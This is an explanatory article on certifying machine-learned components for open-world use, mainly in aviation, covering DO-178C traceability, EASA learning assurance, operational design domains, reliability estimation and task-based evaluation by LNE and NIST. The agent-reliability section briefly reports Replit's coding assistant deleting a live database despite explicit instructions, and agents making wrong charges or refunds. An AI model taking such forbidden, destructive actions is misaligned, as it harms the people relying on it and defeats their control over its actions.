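# Certifying the reliability of learned components across model families before open-world deployment

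## Learned components and open-world deployment

A learned component is a part of a larger system. An algorithm fits the component's input-output behaviour to example data, whereas a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software by hand. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists possible uses in aviation, including spotting debris on runways, avoiding collisions and recognising air traffic controllers' speech. Where errors can injure people, an authority will normally want to know how often the component will fail, and under which conditions, before anyone relies on it. Certification is the authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use.

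That decision is harder to reach for learned components than for ordinary software. Engineers cannot tell what a trained model will do by inspecting it, and many settings where people want to use such models keep producing inputs that nobody planned for. Much of the literature on this problem concerns aircraft, because aviation's unusually detailed software rules make the problem easy to see.

### Code that traces to requirements, and weights that do not

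DO-178C, the aviation industry's foundational software standard, sorts software into five levels by the worst consequence of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no safety effect). The more serious the consequence, the more objectives the developer has to meet. Much of the standard relies on traceability in both directions. Developers break each system requirement down into high-level requirements and then into low-level ones precise enough to program from, and they derive the tests from the requirements too. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that this lets engineers justify each line of code on board by pointing to a requirement. Developers also measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. Code that no requirement-based test reaches may reveal a missing test, a gap in the requirements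 or a function that nobody intended.

Learned components are built differently. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning (2024) defines a model as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", written here as f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ the parameters. In supervised learning, the most common kind, developers collect inputs x₁ … xₙ with the correct outputs y₁ … yₙ, and an algorithm searches for a θ that makes the total loss Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) small, where ℓ measures how far an output is from the correct one. Developers then usually freeze θ before the component goes into service. The program that computes f can be a short loop of multiplications and additions. In a component that recognises runways, everything specific to that task is in θ, which may contain millions of numbers.

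None of those numbers can be traced individually to a requirement, so the traceability chain breaks. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. A model meets the coverage objectives too easily, because a network performs the same arithmetic for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage.

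An EASA report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the link between requirements and implementation for learned components as "statistical rather than deterministic". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also treats a trained network as breaking the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. That seems too strong for a frozen network on fixed hardware, since a second run normally repeats the first, although the assumption does fail for a text generator that picks its words partly at random. The statistical part is the step from the requirement to the weights. The evidence that a network detects runways is the share of test cases in which it did so.

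Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to certify a frozen network under DO-178C at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. The developer trains the model first, then gives it to the software team as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write code as usual. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so nobody has to trace or review the weights. This does not work from Level C upwards, where somebody must check the low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency, because people cannot do that by reading weights. EASA's proposed supplement, which it calls learning assurance, draws on evidence from the data, the training process and the verification of the finished model.

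### The main model families

The international standard *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2022) describes a machine-learning system in terms of its task, model, data and tools. Very different techniques can produce the model, and a model family is one class of these techniques.

Neural networks pass an input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and they dominate work on images and speech. Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about measured quantities, by averaging their answers or taking a vote. Probabilistic models represent unknown quantities as probability distributions and compute how likely each answer is, given the input. A reinforcement-learned policy maps situations to actions and is trained by trial and error in an environment, often a simulator, that rewards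 good outcomes. Symbolic reasoners derive conclusions from explicit facts and rules. If people wrote all the rules, the reasoner is not a learned component, though it may be an alternative to one. Hybrids combine two or more of these approaches, for example a network that finds objects and a set of rules that determines the response to them. General-purpose generative models, such as large language models, produce text, images or code in response to a prompt, and people use them for tasks the developers did not specifically plan for.

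These classes overlap. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, for example, is often a neural network. EASA's taxonomy has data-driven, symbolic and statistical approaches, plus a hybrid category that includes large language models. The 2024 issue of its guidance covered only supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. A proposed third issue, which EASA opened for comment in June 2026, would add reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA reports that some applicants are returning to symbolic methods because of aviation's safety standards.

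### An invented example: the aircraft detector

The following detector and all its numbers are invented. A component on a small aeroplane takes in video from a forward-facing camera and warns the pilot when another aircraft is near. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* (2026) reports that, according to EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, a real AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026.

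Three teams build the hypothetical detector from the same camera feed. The first trains a neural network on the video frames. The second uses a fixed program to find small spots in each frame and measure their size, contrast and movement, then trains an ensemble of 300 decision trees on those measurements. The third writes rules by hand for the same measurements, such as "warn if a spot grows for two seconds and stays in the same place in the frame", because an aircraft on a collision course tends to look like that. All three versions output one label, "traffic" or "clear", for every ten seconds of flight.

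Each ten-second stretch is one demand, an occasion when the component must give a correct output. The correct label is "traffic" if another aircraft was within 3 km in the camera's field of view at any time during the stretch, and "clear" otherwise. A miss is a demand where the correct label is "traffic" but the component outputs "clear", and a false alarm is the reverse.

Suppose the network handles 10,000 demands over about 28 hours of flight, and 50 of them contain an aircraft. It misses one aircraft and raises 20 false alarms. It has failed on only 0.21% of the demands but missed 2% of the aircraft. A useless detector that always output "clear" would fail on only 0.5% of the demands. Any reliability claim therefore has to include the types of failure counted and how often aircraft appear.

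The third team has one advantage, which is that it can trace its code to requirements line by line. This shows that the code meets its requirements, but not that the requirements cover every aircraft. An aircraft that crosses the frame quickly never satisfies the rule about staying in place, yet the software will still pass every test the team derived from that rule.

### Testing, evaluation and the words around them

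Machine learning researchers, software engineers and regulators use the same few words in different senses. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed common definitions, and a glossary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines "evaluation" almost identically. The table follows the paper's usage, but defines "benchmark" slightly more broadly and adds "certification".

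| Term | Meaning | For the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any assessment against stated criteria, with or without running the component | Covers the next four rows |
| Testing | Running the component on chosen test cases, each with an input, a procedure and an expected outcome | Replaying recorded flights and counting misses and false alarms |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test conditions, a scoring rule and a protocol that allow comparison between systems | One set of recordings on which all three teams run their versions |
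| Verification | Confirming that the component meets its specified requirements | Checking a requirement such as "misses at most 2% of aircraft" |
| Validation | Confirming that the component serves its intended use | Finding out whether pilots with the detector avoid traffic in time |
| Certification | A competent body's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use | The authority's approval of the aeroplane with the detector on board |

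A detector can pass verification but fail validation. For example, it may meet every requirement of a specification that covers only powered aeroplanes, yet be of little use to a pilot where most of the local traffic is gliders. Verification can also be done without running the detector, for instance by proving mathematically that a slight change in brightness never changes the label. A draft ISO/IEC specification treats formal methods and simulation as supplements to testing, not replacements for it.

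"Validation" causes confusion because it has a second meaning in machine learning, where a validation set is a portion of the data that developers use to compare and tune candidate models. A good score on that set is a development result and gives an authority no evidence that the model is fit for use.

It also matters whether an evaluation covers the model alone or the whole system. Xia and colleagues point out that a good object-recognition model does not make a self-parking car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre and avoid obstacles. Similarly, a system would fail if its model correctly labelled "traffic" but the label reached the pilot too late for a turn. Vidot and colleagues describe how aviation uses "qualification" for the software item and "certification" for the product that carries it. Certification also depends on settled requirements, and those for learned components are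 still being developed. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, and its responses to comments were still pending in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

### The open world

A deployment is open-world if its mix of inputs can change after approval and it can receive kinds of input that nobody listed beforehand. Most outdoor uses of cameras have both properties.

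A change in the mix of inputs can raise the false alarm rate even when nobody has altered the detector. For example, the detector might move from an inland airfield, where gulls appear in one demand in 1,000, to the coast, where they appear in one in 20. If the network labels a gull "traffic" one time in ten, false alarms from gulls rise from one in 10,000 demands to one in 200. Testers who know the failure rate for each kind of input can at least calculate the new total once they know the new mix.

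They have no rate to work with for an unlisted kind. If a detector's developers never thought of paragliders, it will still give the first one it encounters one of the two labels, and no earlier test indicates which. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, so a high score on held-back recordings supports a claim only about more flights of the same sort. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (2026) lists rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data among the conditions that may fall outside that distribution.

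### The operational design domain and its gaps

Engineers respond by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a component is meant to work. For the invented detector, these might be daylight, visibility above 5 km, a height between 300 and 3,000 metres, and a clean lens. EASA also asks the developer to state how the values are distributed within each range and how one parameter limits another. For example, a low sun might require better visibility. The developer uses the domain to decide which data to collect, and an onboard monitor can check during flight whether conditions are still within it.

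Developers of self-driving cars usually build the operational design domain out of scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked vehicles. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), by a team that includes Ganesh Pai of NASA Ames and Emmanuelle Escorihuela of Airbus, starts instead from the parameters of the data and the dimensions along which to record them.

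Neither method yields a complete description when the input is a camera image. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway. Nobody can write down every way a runway may appear across all weather, light and sensor faults, so developers collect up to millions of images to stand in for the missing specification. They then have to show that the images represent the domain, which again requires knowing what the domain contains. Listing more parameters is of limited help. Twenty parameters, each divided into five bands, give 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) combinations, and the images within each combination still differ in many ways that no parameter records.

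Limits on language inputs are even harder to define. A developer can bound the radio noise, the speaker's accent or the vocabulary, but an air traffic controller can combine familiar words into an instruction that nobody has given before, and no range of values defines which meanings a component can handle. By contrast, if a component takes in only a few numbers, such as the distance, bearing and speed of another aircraft, a developer can state the limits of every input exactly, although circumstances that the numbers leave out may still matter.

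EASA uses separate terms for the ways an input can fall outside what the developer prepared for. An outlier lies beyond the range of at least one stated parameter, as when the detector's aeroplane descends to 200 metres. Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training data but may lie inside the domain, as winter flights might if all the recordings date from summer. A novelty is within the range of every stated parameter but would fall outside the domain if the developer had thought to include another parameter. For example, smoke from a distant wildfire could turn the sky orange and leave visibility at 8 km. The detector's domain has no parameter for sky colour, so a monitor that compares each parameter with its range would not flag the input.

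EASA's concept paper calls a "correct and complete" definition of the domain a prerequisite for data of adequate quality, yet it attributes novelties to an incompletely characterised domain and lets developers add the missing parameter later under an upgrade policy. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, observes that learning assurance depends on these definitions but that developers receive no further guidance on how to write them, and it proposes a tabular language for the purpose. Such a table makes a domain easier to review and compare, but it still contains only the parameters that somebody thought to enter.

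## What it means for a learned component to be reliable

### The engineering definition

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function, without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of demands. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition assumes an agreed meaning of "failure", a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. The invented aircraft detector meets these assumptions, at least roughly. A wrong label on a ten-second stretch is a failure, and the operational design domain bounds the conditions. Engineers can estimate the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in actual use, from flight records.

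For components that respond to separate demands, engineers usually quote the probability of failure on demand, p. If failures on different demands are independent, the probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. The neural-network detector failed on 0.21% of its demands and faces 360 of them an hour, so its chance of a failure-free hour is 0.9979³⁶⁰, or about 47%, although most of the failures would be false alarms. Independence is a simplification, because consecutive stretches of video look alike and a gull that causes one false alarm may cause three in a row. If failures cluster, more hours will pass without a failure for the same p.

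The definition doesn't refer to how the component works, so an evaluator can measure p the same way for the network, the tree ensemble and the hand-written rules. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) similarly argue that a suitable testing process could justify relying on an opaque model. They compare this to medicine, where doctors use many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because clinical trials have shown that they work.

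### Weighting failure rates by actual use

The earlier calculation for gulls at the coast is one case of a general formula. If qᵢ is the probability that a demand in actual use is of kind i, and fᵢ is the failure rate on demands of that kind, then

p = Σ qᵢ fᵢ

where the sum runs over all kinds of demand and the qᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose the network detector fails on 0.1% of demands in clear air and on 4% in light haze that still meets the 5 km visibility limit. The developers' test set has 5% haze, but the aeroplane then goes to a region where haze makes up 30% of use:

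- Test set: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%
- Actual use: 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.27%

The same detector is now more than four times as likely to fail. Haze accounts for about two thirds of the failures on the test set but 94% of those in use, which makes it a higher priority for the developers. Halving the failure rate in clear air would only reduce the overall failure rate in use from 1.27% to 1.24%, whereas halving the rate in haze would reduce the overall rate to 0.67%.

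This calculation assumes that the failure rate for each kind of demand stays the same when the mix changes. The rate may change if the kinds are too broad. "Haze" could include both midday haze and haze with a low sun, and the 4% would then depend on how often each occurred. The relationship between input and correct output can also change. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among infected people. The old failure rates would then no longer apply, and reweighting them would not correct the estimate.

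### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) avoid overly broad kinds of input in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* by dividing the input space into small cells and applying the weighted sum to those. They designed the method for deep-learning classifiers but describe it as model-agnostic because it starts from a finished model and tests how that model labels inputs.

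The first step divides the inputs into cells smaller than the shortest distance between any two examples with different correct labels, so that all inputs in a cell should share one correct label. In the simplest demonstration, where the inputs are points on a square, this gives 62,500 cells. The second step covers the operational profile by fitting a smooth probability density to the collected data, which provides each cell's weight qᵢ. The third step covers robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the output. It estimates fᵢ by drawing random inputs from inside the cell and counting how many the model labels wrongly.

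The space of possible images has far too many dimensions to divide into cells directly, so Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most heavily weighted ones. They tried the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

| Data | Error on the ordinary test set | Average failure rate over cells | Estimate weighted by use |
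|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

If the method is right, ordinary test error overstated the failure rate for the points and understated it for the images, especially the photographs. For the points, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the model's mistakes fall near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

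The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Zhao and colleagues treat the collected data as a random sample from actual use, though they acknowledge that developers often collect balanced data so that the model learns every category. Where a cell contains no examples, they take the majority vote of the model's own outputs as the correct label. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell would therefore be scored as correct, and cells without data are a main concern in open-world deployment. The paper also reports a confidence bound of 0.4899% for the points, but its formula gives about 0.88% with the variance listed in the same row, so the listed variance may be a standard deviation.

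Computing time also limits the method. At the reported speeds, the 170,000 MNIST cells would take about 20 hours one after another, and the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells about 43 hours. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method looks more practical for the tree ensemble, whose input is a handful of measurements, than for the network, whose input is video frames.

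In a longer follow-up, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish this kind of assessment from debug testing, where testers try to find as many failures as they can. Debug testing helps developers improve a component, but it doesn't estimate p. If a team searches for difficult hazy clips and the detector fails on 200 out of 1,000, that doesn't mean it will fail on 20% of demands in flight.

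### Properties that are easily confused with reliability

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a set of cases. It equals 1 − p only if that set has the same mix of inputs as actual use. In the haze example, the detector is 99.7% accurate on the test set, but its reliability per demand in the new region is 98.7%. Accuracy also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a system that always fails on the same identifiable tasks with one that fails at the same rate on unpredictable tasks. People can take over the tasks that the first system fails on, but they can't tell which tasks to take over from the second.

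A component is consistent if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input. The hand-written detector consistently misses aircraft that cross the frame quickly, so the pilot gets no warning of them. Because the fault is consistent, engineers can reproduce it and write a new rule.

A classifier can be robust and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels everything "dogs", so no change to the picture changes its output. They call robustness to the correct label "astuteness", and only astuteness supports a claim about reliability. A network can also be reliable without being robust. For example, a specially designed printed pattern might make a network miss any aircraft painted with it, but the network could remain highly reliable wherever no aircraft carries the pattern.

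A component is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, the detector could output a probability instead of a label, and report a 0.5% chance of traffic on every demand. Since 50 of the 10,000 demands contain an aircraft, its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated overall, but useless to the pilot because they would be the same whether or not an aircraft was present.

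A component can be reliable and still unsafe. Suppose two detectors each fail on 10 demands in 10,000, so p is 0.1% for both. The first detector's failures are all false alarms, while the second's are all missed aircraft on a collision course. Dong and colleagues treat a safety claim as a claim about the probability of safety-relevant failures, to which the same statistics apply. If fᵢ counts only misses, the sum falls to zero for the first detector but stays at 0.1% for the second, whose 10 misses are a fifth of all the aircraft it encounters. An authority would therefore need a separate limit for each type of failure, as well as one for the total.

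### Reliability scores for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover several of these properties together. They study AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, to carry out tasks in many steps. In one of their motivating cases, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions against such changes.

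The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, and the automotive and process industries. A February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

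The team tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA provided 165 general-assistant questions that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They used another language model to assess how often the agents broke rules and how serious the violations were.

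| Dimension | What the team measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same over repeated runs | Agents often fail on tasks they have solved before, and they vary the order of their actions more than the types |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and rewording | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but sensitivity to rewording varies widely |
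| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success, and is higher for tasks the agent gets right | The match has improved in recent models, but on GAIA they are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

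Reliability did not rise as fast as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues report moderate reliability gains on τ-bench over 24 months and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose on both. In the results table of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most of the spread in reliability comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84.

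The ranges differ partly because of how the scores are defined. Robustness, for example, is accuracy under altered conditions divided by the agent's normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from 16% to 15% scores about 0.94. Outcome consistency for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1. The least accurate agent in the table has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.69 of an agent that is right two thirds of the time. Even a weak agent therefore starts from a high value and has less room to improve, so comparing the two slopes gives little information about the size of the gap.

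Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that they deliberately use "accuracy" for the rate of failures and "reliability" for their nature. This nearly reverses the engineering usage, in which reliability refers to the rate. An agent that fails on five tasks out of six is unreliable by the engineering definition, whatever its pattern of failure, yet its overall score here is 0.69.

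They argue that the classical definition does not yet transfer to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous, and nobody can list in advance every web page and instruction it will meet. They present the metrics as a working substitute until those questions are settled. This seems right for a general assistant, but less so for a component with one bounded task. An airline could log its customers' requests, define a wrong refund and estimate p for its own service agent, even if that agent contains the same language model as the general assistant.

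The results have also needed corrections. The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or online. The team fixed both problems, and the general trend remained after they added newer models. They tested only one agent design per benchmark and acknowledge that other designs could produce different profiles. They also concede in their post that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through the preprint's data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

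### A quality model for machine-learning components

Developers who need to turn these distinctions into requirements can use a quality model, a structured list of properties to specify and test. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, February 2026) presents one. The team collected 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, merged duplicates and removed attributes that can be checked only on a whole system. This left 30 attributes in seven categories.

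The model defines several of the properties above separately. Reliability is the ability to perform specified functions without failure under normal operation, while robustness is the ability to stay correct under specified faults or conditions. Repeatability means equivalent results for equivalent inputs, and functional correctness means meeting the performance requirements that come from the larger system. The model has no separate entry for calibration. Its definition of reliability doesn't specify "normal operation", so a developer has to supply the operational profile and a value for p.

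Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 about how important each attribute was and how hard it was to test. Respondents rated reliability among the five most important, along with testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness. The five least important were domain adaptability, portability, replaceability, reusability and explainability. Respondents considered resistance to malicious use the hardest attribute to test, followed by resilience, the ability to maintain acceptable service despite technical problems.

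Before rating the list, respondents described in their own words which properties they test or should test. Measures of predictive quality, mainly accuracy, made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and no other group exceeded about 6%. Practitioners thus rate reliability highly when they see it on a list, but they think of accuracy first. They also said that 70% of the 44 groups of properties they had named apply to both traditional models and large language models, which is some evidence that one list can serve several model families. The sample was small and by invitation only, and just over half of the respondents had at most read about quality attributes.

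## How task and data type determine what an evaluation measures

An evaluator must define failure before measuring a component's probability of failure on demand. The definition comes from the task, which is the transformation of inputs into outputs that the component must perform. The data type, or form of the input, determines which disturbances are realistic and how much work it takes to establish the ground truth, the correct outputs that the evaluator compares with the component's own. The evaluator can settle most of this without knowing whether the component is a neural network or a set of rules.

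### How the task defines an error

CEN-CENELEC's *Taxonomy of AI tasks in computer vision* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies, defines a task as a specific problem that involves interpreting or transforming visual data. To count failures, an evaluator needs a more exact definition that states which inputs may occur, which outputs the component may give, and a distance d(ŷ, y) between the component's output ŷ and the correct output y. A demand is a failure if d exceeds a stated tolerance. For a label, d is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the tolerance is 0.

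The invented aircraft detector outputs a label. If it instead had to draw a box around each aircraft in the same camera feed, the evaluator would have to match boxes to aircraft before counting misses or false alarms. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), uses intersection over union for this, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5.

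Suppose a distant aircraft is 12 pixels wide and 4 high, and the predicted box is the right size but 3 pixels too far right and 1 too low. The true and predicted boxes share 9 × 3 = 27 pixels and together cover 48 + 48 − 27 = 69, so the ratio of shared to total area is 0.39. The evaluator records a miss and a false alarm. With the same offset on a nearby aircraft of 120 by 40 pixels, the ratio is 0.91 and the box counts as correct. If the task were only to output "traffic", the component would have been right both times.

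If the component had to estimate the aircraft's distance, every answer would be slightly wrong, and the tolerance would determine which errors counted as failures. Suppose one estimator is always wrong by 100 metres, while another is exact on 95% of demands and wrong by 2 km on the rest. Both have a mean error of 100 metres. With a tolerance of 500 metres, the first never fails and the second has a probability of failure on demand of 5%.

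Some tasks have many correct outputs. In a survey for the OECD, Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro report that machine translation systems scored about 35% on a metric that accepted only one translation of each text, but over 70% when people judged the results. For image generation, evaluators often compare the distribution of generated images with that of real ones, because no single image is the right answer. This comparison describes a whole batch, which can have a realistic distribution and still include some unusable images, so it doesn't give a failure rate per demand.

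### Disturbances and ground truth

Messina and colleagues list past evaluation results that show how strongly performance depends on conditions. Speech recognition succeeded 75–97% of the time, depending on the type of speech and the noise. An underwater robot picked up and moved a pole in 50–80% of attempts, depending largely on the lighting. Walking robots in a climatic chamber climbed stairs successfully 40–100% of the time, depending on the temperature. Current systems may do better, but the relevant conditions still differ between data types, so changing the room temperature would tell an evaluator little about a transcription program.

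Conditions also combine. CEN-CENELEC's taxonomy gives the example of detecting pedestrians from a fast car at night in heavy rain, where motion blur and reflections make the images harder to interpret. An evaluation that varies light, rain and speed one at a time could miss their combined effect.

The way people collect data can distort a test. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) calls this a channel effect and gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that can succeed by recognising image resolution, because all its cat pictures are high-resolution and all its dog pictures are low-resolution. Similarly, if the detector's developers filmed all the "traffic" clips with a new camera and all the "clear" clips with an old one, a network might learn to recognise the camera. A test set filmed the same way would not reveal the problem.

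ISO/IEC also warns against information leakage, where a model benefits from information it will not have in service. In its example, a model must tell native from non-native Spanish speakers, but recordings of the same people appear in both the training and the test data. The model can then recognise the person instead of the accent. For the aircraft detector, neighbouring ten-second stretches of a flight look almost the same, so developers should put each flight entirely in either the training or the test data.

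Ground truth may come from instruments or from people. Instruments are cheaper per demand once installed, but they don't always measure what the task requires. A position logger on another aircraft records how far away that aircraft is, but not whether a cloud hid it. Human annotators can judge visibility, but they disagree, and their disagreement limits the claims an evaluator can check.

Suppose two annotators independently watch 10,000 stretches of video. Each marks 50 as "traffic", but they agree on only 40 of these. They still agree on 99.8% of all stretches, because nearly all of them are obviously clear. Cohen's kappa, a measure that ISO/IEC suggests for ground truth, corrects for agreement by chance:

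κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators labelled at random with the same frequencies. Since pₑ = 0.005² + 0.995² = 0.99005, κ is about 0.80. The annotators agree on 40 "traffic" stretches, but each marked 10 more that the other considers clear, so 20 are disputed. With this much disagreement, an evaluator could not use the labels to check a requirement that the detector miss at most 2% of aircraft.

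Discarding the disputed cases is the simplest remedy, but it makes the test easier than actual use. Messina and colleagues explain that human performance on many test sets is 100% by definition, because people made the reference labels and removed the examples they were unsure about. In the detector's test set, the removed examples would probably include distant aircraft in haze, and a pilot needs to know how the detector handles those.

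### How LNE and NIST organise their evaluations

France's national metrology laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), has long evaluated AI by task. It had carried out more than 950 evaluations since 2008, according to Avrin's earlier OECD chapter, *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*. These covered areas including translation, speaker recognition, medical devices, driver assistance and weeding robots.

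LNE treats the system under test as a black box that transforms input data into outputs. Messina and colleagues also use input data and transformation to divide AI into fields and sub-fields. For example, extracting information from a single picture belongs to "recognition", and analysing video belongs to "motion analysis". This classification does not depend on the type of algorithm. Avrin adds that the type of algorithm should still influence the number and choice of test cases, which matters in the dispute over organising guidelines by model family.

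The client who pays for an evaluation specifies the task. LNE then checks whether it can make the criteria objective, obtain the test data and compare the candidate systems fairly. Each evaluation follows a written plan with five items:

- the task or tasks
- the characteristics to measure, such as performance or safety
- the metrics, each with a formula
- the test data or test environment
- the tools for collecting and comparing results

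An evaluator can choose the wrong metric even when the task looks simple. Evaluators usually score speech transcription by word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words actually spoken. If a program transcribes "descend to two thousand feet" as "descend to ten thousand feet", its error rate is 20%, or one word in five. If it drops "please" from "please descend to two thousand feet", its error rate is 17%, although only the wrong altitude could cause a collision. LNE has also used a metric that focuses on named entities, such as people and places, in transcripts. For air traffic control, an evaluator could go further and redefine the task as extracting the instructed altitude, so that losing "please" would not be an error.

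Under Avrin's rules for fair evaluation, an independent evaluator tests all systems in similar conditions, so that one robot is not tested in heavy rain and another in sunshine. Developers must not know the test data or test site in advance, even if their systems are hand-written, because a programmer who has seen the test can write rules to suit it. LNE publishes the test conditions afterwards so that others can repeat the experiment. Developers can then tune their next versions to the old test, so a later round needs new data. Before the official tests, a dry run shows whether the plan is realistic and treats the competing technologies fairly.

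LNE divides its benchmarks into two kinds. A functionality benchmark tests an ability that has little use by itself, such as a robot's ability to locate itself. A task benchmark tests a whole activity that achieves something useful, such as finding and fetching an object. "Task" here has a narrower meaning than a transformation of inputs into outputs. A failed fetch does not show whether the robot's vision, navigation or grip was at fault, and good scores for the separate parts do not guarantee that they work together. Avrin recommends using both kinds of benchmark. For the aircraft detector, labelling the video is a functionality, and keeping the aeroplane clear of traffic is the task it serves.

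In some designs, an evaluator can't test the internal steps separately. The detector with the tree ensemble first finds spots and then classifies them, so an evaluator can measure both steps. If it finds 99% of aircraft and correctly classifies 99% of those, it detects about 98% overall. The neural network goes straight from video to label, so it produces no list of spots to check. Avrin gives the similar example of a dialogue system trained as a single model, where nobody can test name recognition separately. Functionality benchmarks that apply to every design can therefore use only the inputs and outputs that all the designs share.

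The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began evaluating speaker recognition in 1996 and video search in 2001. Another early evaluation campaign tested systems on detecting and tracking topics in the news. Messina and colleagues say it ended after three rounds partly because its central concepts were vaguely defined and partly because its goals were too ambitious for the technology of the time. Developers had to agree on what a "topic" was before they could agree on an error rate for detecting one.

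NIST's assembly boards, on which robots insert pegs, mesh gears and thread cables, provide some evidence that one benchmark can test very different techniques. Some teams program the movements by guiding the robot's arm through them. A 2021 experiment cited by Messina and colleagues used tasks derived from the boards to test a robot that had learned by trial and error. After 12 hours of training, it plugged an HDMI cable into a moving socket about as well as people did. LNE has likewise evaluated a rule-based system that extracts relations between phrases in administrative documents.

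The boards also show a weakness of treating a system as a black box. Messina and colleagues estimate that fully autonomous robots would succeed on less than 20% of the first board's tasks and less than 10% of the other two boards' tasks, but careful programming for a known layout gives better results. A success rate on one fixed layout doesn't distinguish a robot that can find a hole from one that repeats a stored movement. Evaluators can tell the two apart by moving the hole without telling the teams where.

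### International standards for each task

ISO/IEC's 2022 framework for machine learning lists five tasks and allows for others. Classification assigns an input to a category, and regression predicts a number. Clustering groups similar items without predefined categories, anomaly detection finds unusual items, and dimensionality reduction describes data with fewer variables.

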